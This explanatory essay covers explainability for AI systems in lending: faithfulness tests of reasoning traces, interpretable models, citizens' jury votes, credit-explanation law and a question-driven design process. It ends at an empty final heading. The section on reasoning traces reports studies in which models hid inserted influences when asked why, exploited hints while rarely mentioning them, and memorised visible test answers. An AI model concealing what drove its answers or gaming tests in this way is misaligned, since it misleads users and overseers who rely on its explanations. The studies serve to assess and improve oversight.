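In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch using only valid solutions to artificial school maths problems, for which a program can check every step. On problems harder than any in training, 31.6 per cent of the right answers came with an invalid reasoning trace. More than half of these traces passed the checks of form and arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities, a mistake a reader could easily miss.

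The researchers then trained models on traces from other problems. These models still answered 82 per cent of familiar problems correctly, mostly short ones, even though their traces were about quantities unrelated to the question. Models trained on slightly scrambled traces wrote no traces that passed the checks, yet they got 60.1 per cent of the hardest problems right, compared with 58.0 per cent for models trained on valid traces.

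Puduppully and colleagues' experiments show that a model can benefit from writing a trace that would make no sense as an explanation. The models had only 124 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and Puduppully and colleagues don't claim that traces never matter.

### Picking out the steps that matter

A clerk won't read every line of a long trace, but will look for the steps that seem important. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text shows which steps matter. They stopped a model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step matters if it substantially changes this proportion.

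In one geometry problem, the model wrote two remarks that sound equally important. The first, that it might have made an error in the setup, had no effect on its chance of reaching the answer. The second, written later, was that the error might be in the coordinates of a point. This remark raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent, because it led the model to find a wrong sign.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to identify the steps that mattered. Even the best of these judges scored far below the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for this task did better, but mainly when the original answer was wrong. Of the 0.5 per cent of steps they rated most important, 55 to 60 per cent did matter in wrong solutions, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in right ones. Wrong solutions may have been easier to judge partly because the decisive step was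 often the one that stated the answer.

No people took part in this test, so it isn't known how well a clerk would do. The participants in *When the Chain Breaks* looked in different places. Some examined the initial plan, others examined the key assumptions, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself.

"Important" also has a narrow meaning here. A step can be logically essential but score zero because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. Still, the method can reveal when a model takes a shortcut. When Du and colleagues added a cue to moral questions, the cue usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, and only 15 per cent of a small model's responses contained a step that mattered, down from 58 per cent without the cue.

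### Asking the model afterwards

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations models give when asked by inserting text into their reasoning traces. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a reason for leaving him out, either a hostile one, such as hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as the misuse of his name by pseudoscientific groups. Afterward, they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

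| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still had the expected item | Explanations that disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hostile | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Hostile | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hostile | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted text, the expected item appeared in more than 99 per cent of lists, so the traces influenced the answers. But the models usually gave other reasons afterwards, such as including a variety of fields. A user who saw only that explanation would not have known what had influenced the answer.

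The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. According to the paper, the researchers asked "why" only when the item was missing, but its count of 30,000 follow-up questions equals the total number of altered traces. If they asked every time, many of DeepSeek-R1's explanations were about an omission that hadn't occurred. This can't explain Qwen3-8B's results, because that model nearly always left the item out. The situation was also unusual, because the models had to explain words that researchers had put into their traces. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's answer to "why?" as a record of what it did.

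### Predicting what the model will do next

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. If the bank's model writes that it refuses people whose debts exceed half their income, the clerk can predict many of its later recommendations, even if the model sometimes also uses the postcode.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this kind of usefulness for 18 models. A model answered a question, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers compared the improvement with the largest one possible:

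share of the possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations produced between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible gain in accuracy, depending on the model. A rise from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, would be 30 per cent of the possible gain, because it is 9 of the 30 possible points. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

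However, about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle it cited didn't determine both choices, even though it sounds reasonable.

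These predictors were language models, and people may get less out of the same text. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised the accuracy of model judges by about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. That is far more than the two points that people gained in the same study. (Some of the judges' gain may come from guessing more often, since they could apparently decline to guess.)

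People predicted the model's answers best when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. They had trouble when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. Some also relied on a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. For the model judges, traces were no more helpful than explanations written afterwards. A trace may therefore reveal more about a planted hint without making the model's future behaviour easier to predict.

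Older results were less favourable. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes 2023 research in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped predict the model's behaviour.

### When traces deserve more trust

Traces seem to be more informative when the model needs them to solve the task. Du and colleagues cite earlier research that found this, and their own measurements fit it. Solutions to difficult competition problems almost always contained at least one step that mattered, which was less common in solutions to easier problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into traces to see whether the rest of the text follows them, also links the trace's causal role to task difficulty.

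This makes sense, because a model that can't solve a long calculation in one go has to write down intermediate results and use them. It may be able to judge a short loan file without writing anything down first. The bank should therefore be cautious about applying encouraging results from difficult maths problems to its own recommendations.

Training can also help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mentioned cues significantly more often than other models did. Jia and colleagues changed the training procedure itself. In one version, they blocked the answer's direct access to the prompt while computing parameter updates, so that the model had to learn to get its information from the trace. Their methods made shortcuts more visible in the traces, for instance when a model meant to repair a program had only memorised the answers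 to the visible tests. They tested the methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models so that their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. If the bank's model described itself as ignoring postcodes, but its recommendations changed when only the postcode did, training could correct either the description or the behaviour. The bank would presumably want to correct the behaviour, since correcting only the description would leave the applicant no better off.

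Training that rewards only the final result may not help with this. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues used such training in a setting where it taught models to exploit hints, and the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

### What a product may truthfully claim

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that developers shouldn't treat a trace as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They want anyone who makes claims based on traces to also publish the results of faithfulness tests. They would still use traces to communicate with users and monitor models. The bank could follow this advice by describing how each text came about instead of presenting it as the reason for a recommendation.

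| What the clerk sees | What the bank can claim | What would need further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model wrote this before making its recommendation. | These are the reasons for the recommendation. |
| Summary of the trace | Software shortened what the model wrote. | The summary includes everything that mattered. |
| Explanation on request | The model wrote this afterwards, in reply to your question. | The model used these reasons when it made the recommendation. |

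If the bank has tested its model, it could add a sentence such as "When we planted a hint that changed the recommendation, the trace revealed it in 70 per cent of cases." The figure should come from tests of the current model on loan files, because the rates differ widely between models and kinds of hint. The bank also shouldn't present it as the chance that any particular trace is true.

The clerk can still use a trace as a list of claims to check. If the trace mentions three missed payments and the file contains none, the clerk has found a mistake that needs investigating, whether or not that mistake caused the refusal. A mention of the postcode is also a good reason to investigate. If the trace doesn't mention the postcode, that is much weaker evidence that the postcode played no part, as the hint tests show.

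To find out whether the postcode matters, the bank can change it in the file and compare the model's recommendations, as it could with the network. But a language model may give different answers to the same question, so the engineers should run each version of the file several times. If the model recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the applicant's postcode and 4 of 20 with another one, the bank has strong evidence that the postcode affects the recommendation, even if every trace mentions only the debts.

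## Should users' needs or the model's limits come first?

If a bank changes the postcode in an applicant's file and the recommendation changes, it can truthfully tell the applicant so. But the applicant may have asked about something else, such as whether a better-paid job would help. The bank can't truthfully answer every question applicants might ask, and a letter containing everything it can truthfully say would be too long for anyone to read. It could choose what to explain by starting from applicants' needs or from what it is able to say, and there is a reasonable argument for each.

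### The case for users' needs

The argument for starting with users has two premises and a conclusion:

- An explanation is worth what it lets its recipient do.
- Recipients know their own tasks better than the system's developers do.
- Therefore, recipients' needs should decide what the system explains.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argue that most AI researchers build explanations for themselves and not for the intended users. The idea comes from Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers designing it for themselves. To see whether explanation research had the same problem, they reviewed a reading list that people in the field had compiled for a workshop. Of the 17 papers about explanation, 11 cited no research on how people explain things to one another, and only one based its method on such research. Of the 14 that had a method to test, only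 four used data on human behaviour in their evaluation.

This sample is tiny and dates from 2017, and Miller and colleagues call it only illustrative. But *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) repeats the complaint that researchers' interests arguably still drive the field more than the needs of real applications do.

One problem with valuing explanations by what they let people do is that some false explanations are useful. The highlighted punctuation marks that taught users when to distrust a model are an example. According to the psychological research that Miller and colleagues summarise, people also judge explanations more by relevance and usefulness than by truth, and tend to prefer a simple explanation to a more likely one. If recipients decide what an explanation is worth, they could therefore value a simple false explanation more than a complicated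 true one.

Supporters of the argument can reply that people may like an explanation that doesn't help them. The applicant who spent a year paying off debts because of a false letter was satisfied with its explanation, but could have done more with a true one. This is a good reply for letters, since people act on them, but it doesn't address the highlighted punctuation marks, which did help. A designer could keep such highlights, but should present them as a warning and not as the model's reasons.

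The claim that recipients know their tasks best is also open to objection, because recipients don't know the system. An applicant who doesn't know that somebody else's missed payments are in the file can't ask about them, and what people say they need is often a poor guide to what they do need. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who believes that low income is the only good reason to refuse a loan. The officer is shown a list of 20 important features, doesn't understand it, distrusts the model and ignores its predictions, although using them would have improved the bank's lending.

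However, the premise is only that developers know even less about the recipients' work than the recipients do. The bank can accept this without believing everything recipients say, because it can watch them and test what helps.

Knowing what someone wants to find out can make the explanation easier to produce. When a "why" question is a comparison, the bank only has to explain the difference between two cases, which Miller and colleagues say is often easier than listing everything that caused one of them. Suppose an applicant asks why the bank refused them when it accepts other people who owe as much. The bank can take a typical accepted file with the same debts, copy its other facts into the applicant's file one at a time, and see which ones bring the estimate below 20 per cent.

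The conclusion is harder to defend, because people can need an answer that isn't available. An applicant may badly need to know whether the network inferred their ethnic background, but the bank's engineers may be unable to say. If needs alone decided what went into the letter, the bank would be under pressure to make something up. A supporter could reply that the bank should then use a different model that lets it answer the question. That is a serious option, and some researchers recommend it.

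### The case for starting from the limits

The opposing argument has the same structure:

- A false explanation can be worse than none.
- Only some questions about a deep network have faithful answers.
- Therefore, those answers should decide what the system explains.

Martens and colleagues support the claim about false explanations with hypothetical examples from lending. For instance, a bank might cite an applicant's unstable employment when its model doesn't use employment. They conclude that a poor explanation could do more harm than no explanation. The examples don't show how often false explanations occur, but the reasoning is plausible.

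Giving no explanation can also do harm, because an applicant who learns nothing can't correct a mistake. But that applicant knows that something is missing and may ask or appeal, while someone given a convincing false reason is more likely to stop looking. Instead of giving false reasons or staying silent, the bank can always tell applicants which data it used and how to get a human review.

A more serious difficulty is that true explanations can do the same kind of harm. In another of the examples, a bank truthfully tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for less money. It deliberately doesn't tell her that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Martens and colleagues also describe a judge who throws out a plea agreement after reading that the most important features were the defendant's unstable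 job, lack of community support and criminal record. The model had predicted a low risk of reoffending, so the judge misread a list that may have been faithful to the model. Requiring explanations to be true would not prevent either harm.

It's true that only some questions have faithful answers, but this rules out less than one might expect. The impossibility results concern perfect copies of a model and certain uses of feature attribution. The bank can still run the network on a changed file and report the result. It can make millions of true statements this way, and could add that unit 57 had a value of 0.83. The limits of interpretability are a reason to leave some sentences out of the letter, but they don't determine which four or five to include.

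A defender of the argument could point out that the limits matter most for the questions people care about most, such as the one about ethnic background. That is a good reason for the bank to decline those questions, but it doesn't help the bank choose among the ones it can answer.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, recommend checking faithfulness before anything else. Developers can do this without involving users, and it helps them find the source of other problems. This order of testing is sensible, because studying how well people understand a false explanation is mostly a waste of time. But somebody has to choose an explanation before anyone can test it. Bove and colleagues also say that success requires an accurate model, a faithful explanation that addresses the user's needs, and a user who understands it.

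Both arguments therefore have sound premises, but neither shows that users' needs or the model's limits alone should decide what to explain. A statement belongs in the letter only if it is true and helps meet the applicant's needs. This leaves open what to do when no true statement about the network meets an important need.

### Replacing the network

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends using an interpretable model instead of the network for high-stakes decisions. By "interpretable", Rudin usually means that the model's form is restricted so that people can follow it, such as a short list of rules or a score found by adding a few points. She gives no general definition because what counts as interpretable depends on the field.

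Rudin argues, as Rao later did more formally, that an explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong one time in ten, and the reader can't tell when. It can also agree with the model for the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with them. Rudin would call ProPublica's model a summary of predictions instead of an explanation.

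Her best-known evidence that a simple model can be just as accurate also involves COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The program CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, this model and COMPAS had similar rates of right and wrong predictions.

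A model that needs fewer answers also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If staff enter 1 per cent of answers wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three answers.

These results are less relevant to a deep network than they may seem. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would probably be interpretable if the company didn't keep it secret. The comparison therefore shows that a secret, complicated tool can be unnecessary, but it doesn't show that rules can match a deep network.

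Rudin's evidence about credit is closer to the bank's situation. Entrants in a 2018 competition run with data from FICO had to use a black box to predict who would fail to repay, and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed no worse than black boxes on these data. She was on a team that won a prize for an additive model, which adds up separate contributions from facts about the applicant.

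### Loans, images and language

More recent evidence on data like loan files is less favourable to Rudin. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared four kinds of complicated model with an additive model on real datasets. Their score amounts to how often a model ranks a case with the outcome in question above a case without it. The complicated models ranked 91.7 per cent of pairs correctly on average, the additive model 90.0 per cent, and a simple linear model 88.3 per cent.

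Selbæk and Hammer think this favours keeping the black box and explaining it, though they say it doesn't settle the debate. They also built predictors from explanations alone. The one based on SHAP scored 89.5 per cent, so the explanations were nearly as informative about the outcome as the additive model. But a predictor can do well for the wrong reasons, as in the COMPAS example, and accuracy doesn't show whether an applicant could use the explanation to contest a decision.

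The gap of 1.7 percentage points may also overstate how much worse an interpretable model performs. The additive model couldn't account for combinations, such as high debts mattering more for people with short credit histories, but an interpretable model can include a few of these. Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent. Understanding the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions considerably.

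The usual objection to Rudin is that her approach works for tables of meaningful facts but not for images or language. A rule about a single pixel, for example, would be meaningless to users. *Transparent AI* (2025) says that simple models can perform as well as complex ones where the relationships are simple, but that the performance gap may be larger for complex, high-dimensional data.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures it saw in training. To identify a sparrow, it might compare the head, throat and feathers with stored examples and add up the similarities. The examples are therefore part of the computation, rather than an explanation added afterwards. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from, though harder to train.

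Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate simple models. When data is limited, many different models usually predict about equally well, and the larger and more varied this collection is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found such collections to be large in practice. That supports Rudin's starting point, but a large collection of models that can write an essay may not contain a simple one.

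Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which built a language model called Steerling-8B to be interpretable from the start. Near the end of its computation, the model represents the text as a set of concepts, many with human-readable labels. Each concept raises or lowers the score of every possible next word, and anyone with access to the model can see exactly how much. In the company's experiments, this design reduced performance by a small amount that didn't grow with the model's size.

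After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six tests, compared with 55.4 per cent for LLaMA3 8B, a conventional model of similar size. Much of this gap may be due to training, because the company says that comparable models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B's explanations are also incomplete, because some concepts have no human label and an ordinary network still determines which concepts apply. A user could learn that "financial risk" raised the score of the word "refuse", but not fully why the model detected financial risk in the file.

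Interpretable models also take more work. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) says the real trade-off in Rudin's proposal is between interpretability and specialist effort. Rudin accepts the extra work for decisions that can ruin someone's life. She thinks a bigger obstacle is that companies can charge for a secret model but not for three rules that anyone can copy.

The dispute is still open. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off between accuracy and explainability contentious, and cites the lack of an objective measure of interpretability as part of the problem. For a file of 20 facts, though, Rudin has a strong case that the bank should at least try an interpretable model. She suggests either banning black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists or, less strictly, requiring companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The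 weaker rule would let applicants and regulators see how much accuracy the bank gains from its network.

### What two citizens' juries chose

If an interpretable model really is less accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy an explanation is worth. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put this question to two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and discuss a policy question before voting. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, each with 18 members chosen to resemble the population of England. The jurors spent five days questioning expert witnesses and working in small groups.

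The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and making a criminal justice decision in which the risk of reoffending mattered. For each, they chose between three systems. The two juries' combined votes were as follows.

| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
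| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than an expert | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In health care, nearly everyone chose accuracy. Jurors thought an accurate diagnosis would save lives, and that transplant patients mainly needed to know they had been matched with a kidney. One group compared this to winning the lottery, where the order of the balls doesn't matter to the winner. In recruitment, jurors wanted rejected candidates to learn how to improve, and doubted there was a single best person for a job. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision.

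The juries didn't consider loans. They might have treated a refused borrower more like a rejected job applicant than a kidney patient, because borrowers and job applicants may both want to try again.

There are other reasons for caution. On recruitment, Manchester's votes split equally between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the partial explanation. The health care witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses on the other topics were people who would operate the systems, not people the decisions would affect. The jurors were also imagining these situations, so hypothetical bias may have influenced them even after five days of discussion.

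Most importantly, the organisers built the trade-off into the question. They chose accuracy levels to make the options clear rather than using levels measured in real systems. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* similarly told participants that a more accurate AI is often less explainable. Someone who shares Rudin's view would say that both studies offered people a choice they often don't have to make. The votes are still useful where the trade-off is real, and they show that putting users first doesn't always mean giving them more explanation.

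### What the law requires in any case

A bank can't drop a legally required explanation just because applicants would prefer accuracy. In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check.

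The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

This doesn't require an account of the model's internal computation. The bank could not comply by sending the model's 12,301 parameters. It also could not send a clear but false letter, because that wouldn't describe what it actually did. A counterfactual explanation comes close to the court's suggestion. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

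The right covers fully automated decisions that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way, so it may not apply if a clerk genuinely reviews each file. UK courts don't have to follow the 2025 ruling, and the UK changed its rules on automated decisions that year.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that seriously affect them and are based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The explanation is mostly about the system and the procedure, although a bank may need to know what influenced the model before it can identify the main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

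Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so a bank should get legal advice before assuming the delay covers it.

American law is more specific about credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons, usually no more than four. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

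A lender that uses a deep network needs to know something about what drove the network's output, though it doesn't have to describe the computation. It also doesn't have to tell applicants what to change, so a letter can meet the legal minimum without answering the applicant's main question.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that lenders can't avoid giving specific reasons by saying their technology is too complicated. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check which of its statements still stand. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on that guidance, because it comes from the regulation itself.

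French law comes closer to requiring an explanation of the computation, but only for decisions by public bodies. On request, an authority must tell a citizen which data it processed, how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, what operations the algorithm carried out, and which parameters were applied to the citizen's case, with their weighting where appropriate. An authority that uses a points system could do this on a single page, but one that uses a deep network would struggle to give the weighting in a form the citizen could understand.

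## Matching a need to an explanation that can be given

The law determines only part of the bank's letter. To decide the rest, the bank needs a procedure that starts from people's questions and keeps the bank from giving answers it can't support. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) describe a procedure that does the first well. They built it around the XAI Question Bank, with advice from 21 designers, engineers and researchers at one large technology company.

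### From a question to a screen in four steps

In 2020, a team from the company tried the process while working with a large hospital. The planned system would predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay, so that doctors and nurses could give them more attention. The predictions came from a recurrent neural network, a deep network for sequential data, trained mainly on American insurance claims.

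In step one, designers collect questions. The team asked nine doctors and research nurses how they currently judged a patient's risk, and then what they would want to ask an AI system that judged it for them. For each question, the interviewer also asked why they wanted to know and what a good answer would look like. The interviews produced 54 questions, 3 to 12 from each person. One participant asked what a patient's main risk factors were and what had worked for earlier patients with the same risks.

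In step two, the designers group the questions and decide which matter most. All nine participants had asked why a patient was at risk, and six had asked what they could do about it. Five asked about the training data. Four asked about performance, such as which patients the system was worse at judging, but nobody asked for a standard accuracy figure. The designers also turned the reasons people had given into five design goals, such as helping a doctor choose the next step.

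In step three, designers and engineers match each group of questions to a technique. A guide by Liao and colleagues suggests explanations and software for all nine categories of the question bank. The hospital team chose feature attribution for the "why" questions, reusing code from an earlier project. For questions about lowering the risk, it chose the Contrastive Explanation Method, which searches for the features whose change would alter the prediction most. A pop-up panel described the training data. The engineers doubted that a general description of the system's weaknesses would be reliable or very useful, so they showed the uncertainty of each prediction instead.

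In step four, the team builds a design, compares it with the goals from step two and revises it. The first version listed the changes that would lower a patient's predicted risk the most, including changes to past emergency visits, which no doctor can make. One participant had said that suggestions needed to be practical: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers removed unchangeable features from the suggestions, and the designers linked each remaining feature to something a doctor could do. For instance, "Pneumonia risk" led to information about a vaccine and a link for ordering it.

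The team made this revision after an internal review and later showed the design to the same participants. The paper leaves out the final system and the last round of user research for commercial reasons, so it provides no evidence that the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

### Feasible is not the same as faithful

The team considers feasibility in two steps of the process. In step two, it can chart each group of questions by value to users and ease of answering. In step three, the engineers work out which techniques suit the model. The hospital team had already chosen its network for accuracy, so it could use only methods that explain a finished model from outside.

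Both checks establish whether the team can produce an explanation, but not whether the explanation is true. Step four doesn't test this either, because it compares the design with what users wanted. One of the five goals was to increase users' confidence in using the system, and the chatbot study described earlier showed that invented "thinking" can make a system seem more trustworthy. A chart that showed the wrong risk factors could therefore pass all four steps.

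Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their guide doesn't cover concerns about the reliability of such methods, and say teams should discuss those concerns. CSIRO's *XAI Interface*, design advice from Australia's national science agency, also recommends using lists of questions to choose a technique. It names increased trust as a benefit but has no step for checking that the explanations are true.

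The hospital case has another problem, which a faithfulness check wouldn't catch. The method finds changes that lower the *predicted* risk, while a doctor wants to lower the actual risk. If the network treats a prescription as a sign of serious illness, deleting it from the record might lower the prediction, but taking the patient off the drug could be dangerous. The links to medical guidance help because that guidance rests on other evidence. A loan is simpler in this respect, since the bank's decision depends on the estimate itself.

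The team should check faithfulness between steps three and four, before anyone designs a screen. They should write down what users will take the explanation to claim, and the engineers should then test that claim on the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains why the claim has to come first. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and nobody can check a statement's accuracy without knowing what it says.

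"We refused you because of your debts" could mean that the debts were enough to cause the refusal, or that the bank would have accepted the applicant without them. Researchers have a standard test for each meaning. One network from the section on feature attribution starts at 11 per cent and adds 20 points if an applicant has high debts, a short credit history, or both. For an applicant with both, the estimate is 31 per cent. If the engineers keep the debts and replace the short history with a long one, the estimate stays at 31, so the debts were enough. If they remove the debts and keep the short history, it also stays at 31, so the refusal didn't depend on the debts. For a network that adds the 20 points only when both facts are present, the estimate falls to 11 in each test, so the debts weren't enough on their own, but the refusal did depend on them.

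Shanklin and colleagues prove that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They also show that a refusal may have no single true "main reason". In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each fact 2, so a letter limited to two reasons would name the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either fact in the letter. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

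Ranking facts by what happens when each one is corrected doesn't always work either. In the network that adds 20 points for either of two facts, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. The bank therefore has to decide what purpose the reasons should serve before it chooses them. For refusal letters, Shanklin and colleagues recommend comparing the applicant with people close to the approval line, since the applicant wants to know where they fell short. Official American guidance lists a similar comparison as one acceptable method.

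### Six possible responses

Once the bank knows which claims pass the test, it has more options than answering or staying silent.

| Response | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Answer from the model | Engineers can test the answer on this person's case, and it passes. |
| Answer about the system instead | What the person is trying to do depends on the records, the procedure or past results. |
| Make a narrower claim and state what it omits | Part of the answer passes, and people can use that part safely once they know what is missing. |
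| Change the system so that the need disappears | The question arises from a fault or a confusing feature that the bank can remove. |
| Use a simpler model | An important question keeps coming up, a simpler model could answer it, and any loss of accuracy is acceptable. |
| Say that no reliable answer exists | The need is real, no available test supports an answer, and the other responses leave the question open. |

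People often need an explanation of the system, although giving one can dodge the question, for example if an applicant asks "Why me?" and gets a page about the bank's procedures. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviewees needed to know how a system fails as much as how it works, and they needed access to engineers they trusted. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had.

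A narrower claim is safe only if users can easily see what it leaves out. In the FICO data that Cheon and colleagues used, 36.8 per cent of the people refused by a logistic regression model could be accepted only by changing two or more facts together. A list of separate facts would mislead them unless it came with a warning that no single change would be enough.

A simpler model is easiest to adopt early in a project, when, as Liao and colleagues point out, users' needs can influence the choice of model as well as explanation. But a simpler model doesn't always leave applicants with more options. In the same FICO data, 22.2 per cent of the people refused by logistic regression had no way to be accepted, compared with 53.1 per cent for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. But in another credit dataset, the figure was 15.6 per cent for logistic regression and only 0.2 per cent for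 random forests, which also combine many trees. A bank would have to compare the models on its own data.

### The clerk's questions

In this example, the refused applicant owes £8,000 and has an estimate of 31 per cent, above the bank's limit of 20 per cent. All the figures are invented. The clerk sees the recommendation before the applicant does.

A clerk who asks "How far can I rely on this estimate?" needs to know when to override the network. The engineers could answer with the repayment record of earlier applicants with similar estimates, but the bank refused most of these people and so never learned whether they would have repaid. It has results only for the 200 whom clerks accepted anyway, 50 of whom failed to repay. The clerks presumably had good reasons for accepting them, so the default rate among the refused applicants could well have been higher.

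The bank can make a narrower claim: "Of 200 people with similar estimates whom clerks accepted, 50 did not repay. We don't know how many of those we refused would have repaid." The bank can find out whether showing clerks this figure helps by using the test on old applications described earlier. If the figure only makes clerks more willing to override the system in all cases, the bank should drop it.

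The applicant mentioned a new job on the phone, and the clerk needs to know whether the network's estimate already takes it into account. The candidate explanation is a list of the 20 facts the network received, with the date of each. The engineers check the list against the log and run the network on the logged values to confirm that it gives 31 per cent. To test whether the list is useful, the bank needs old cases in which the clerk knew something that wasn't in the file. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people who saw the AI's reasoning followed its advice more often, even when they had information it lacked. The bank should therefore answer with facts about the system, showing the dated list before the recommendation and giving no reasons for the recommendation.

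The clerk may also have to defend the refusal to the applicant. Hoffman and colleagues found that some people need to understand a system well enough to explain it to someone else. The simplest solution is to give the clerk the same checked sentences that appear in the applicant's letter.

### The applicant's questions

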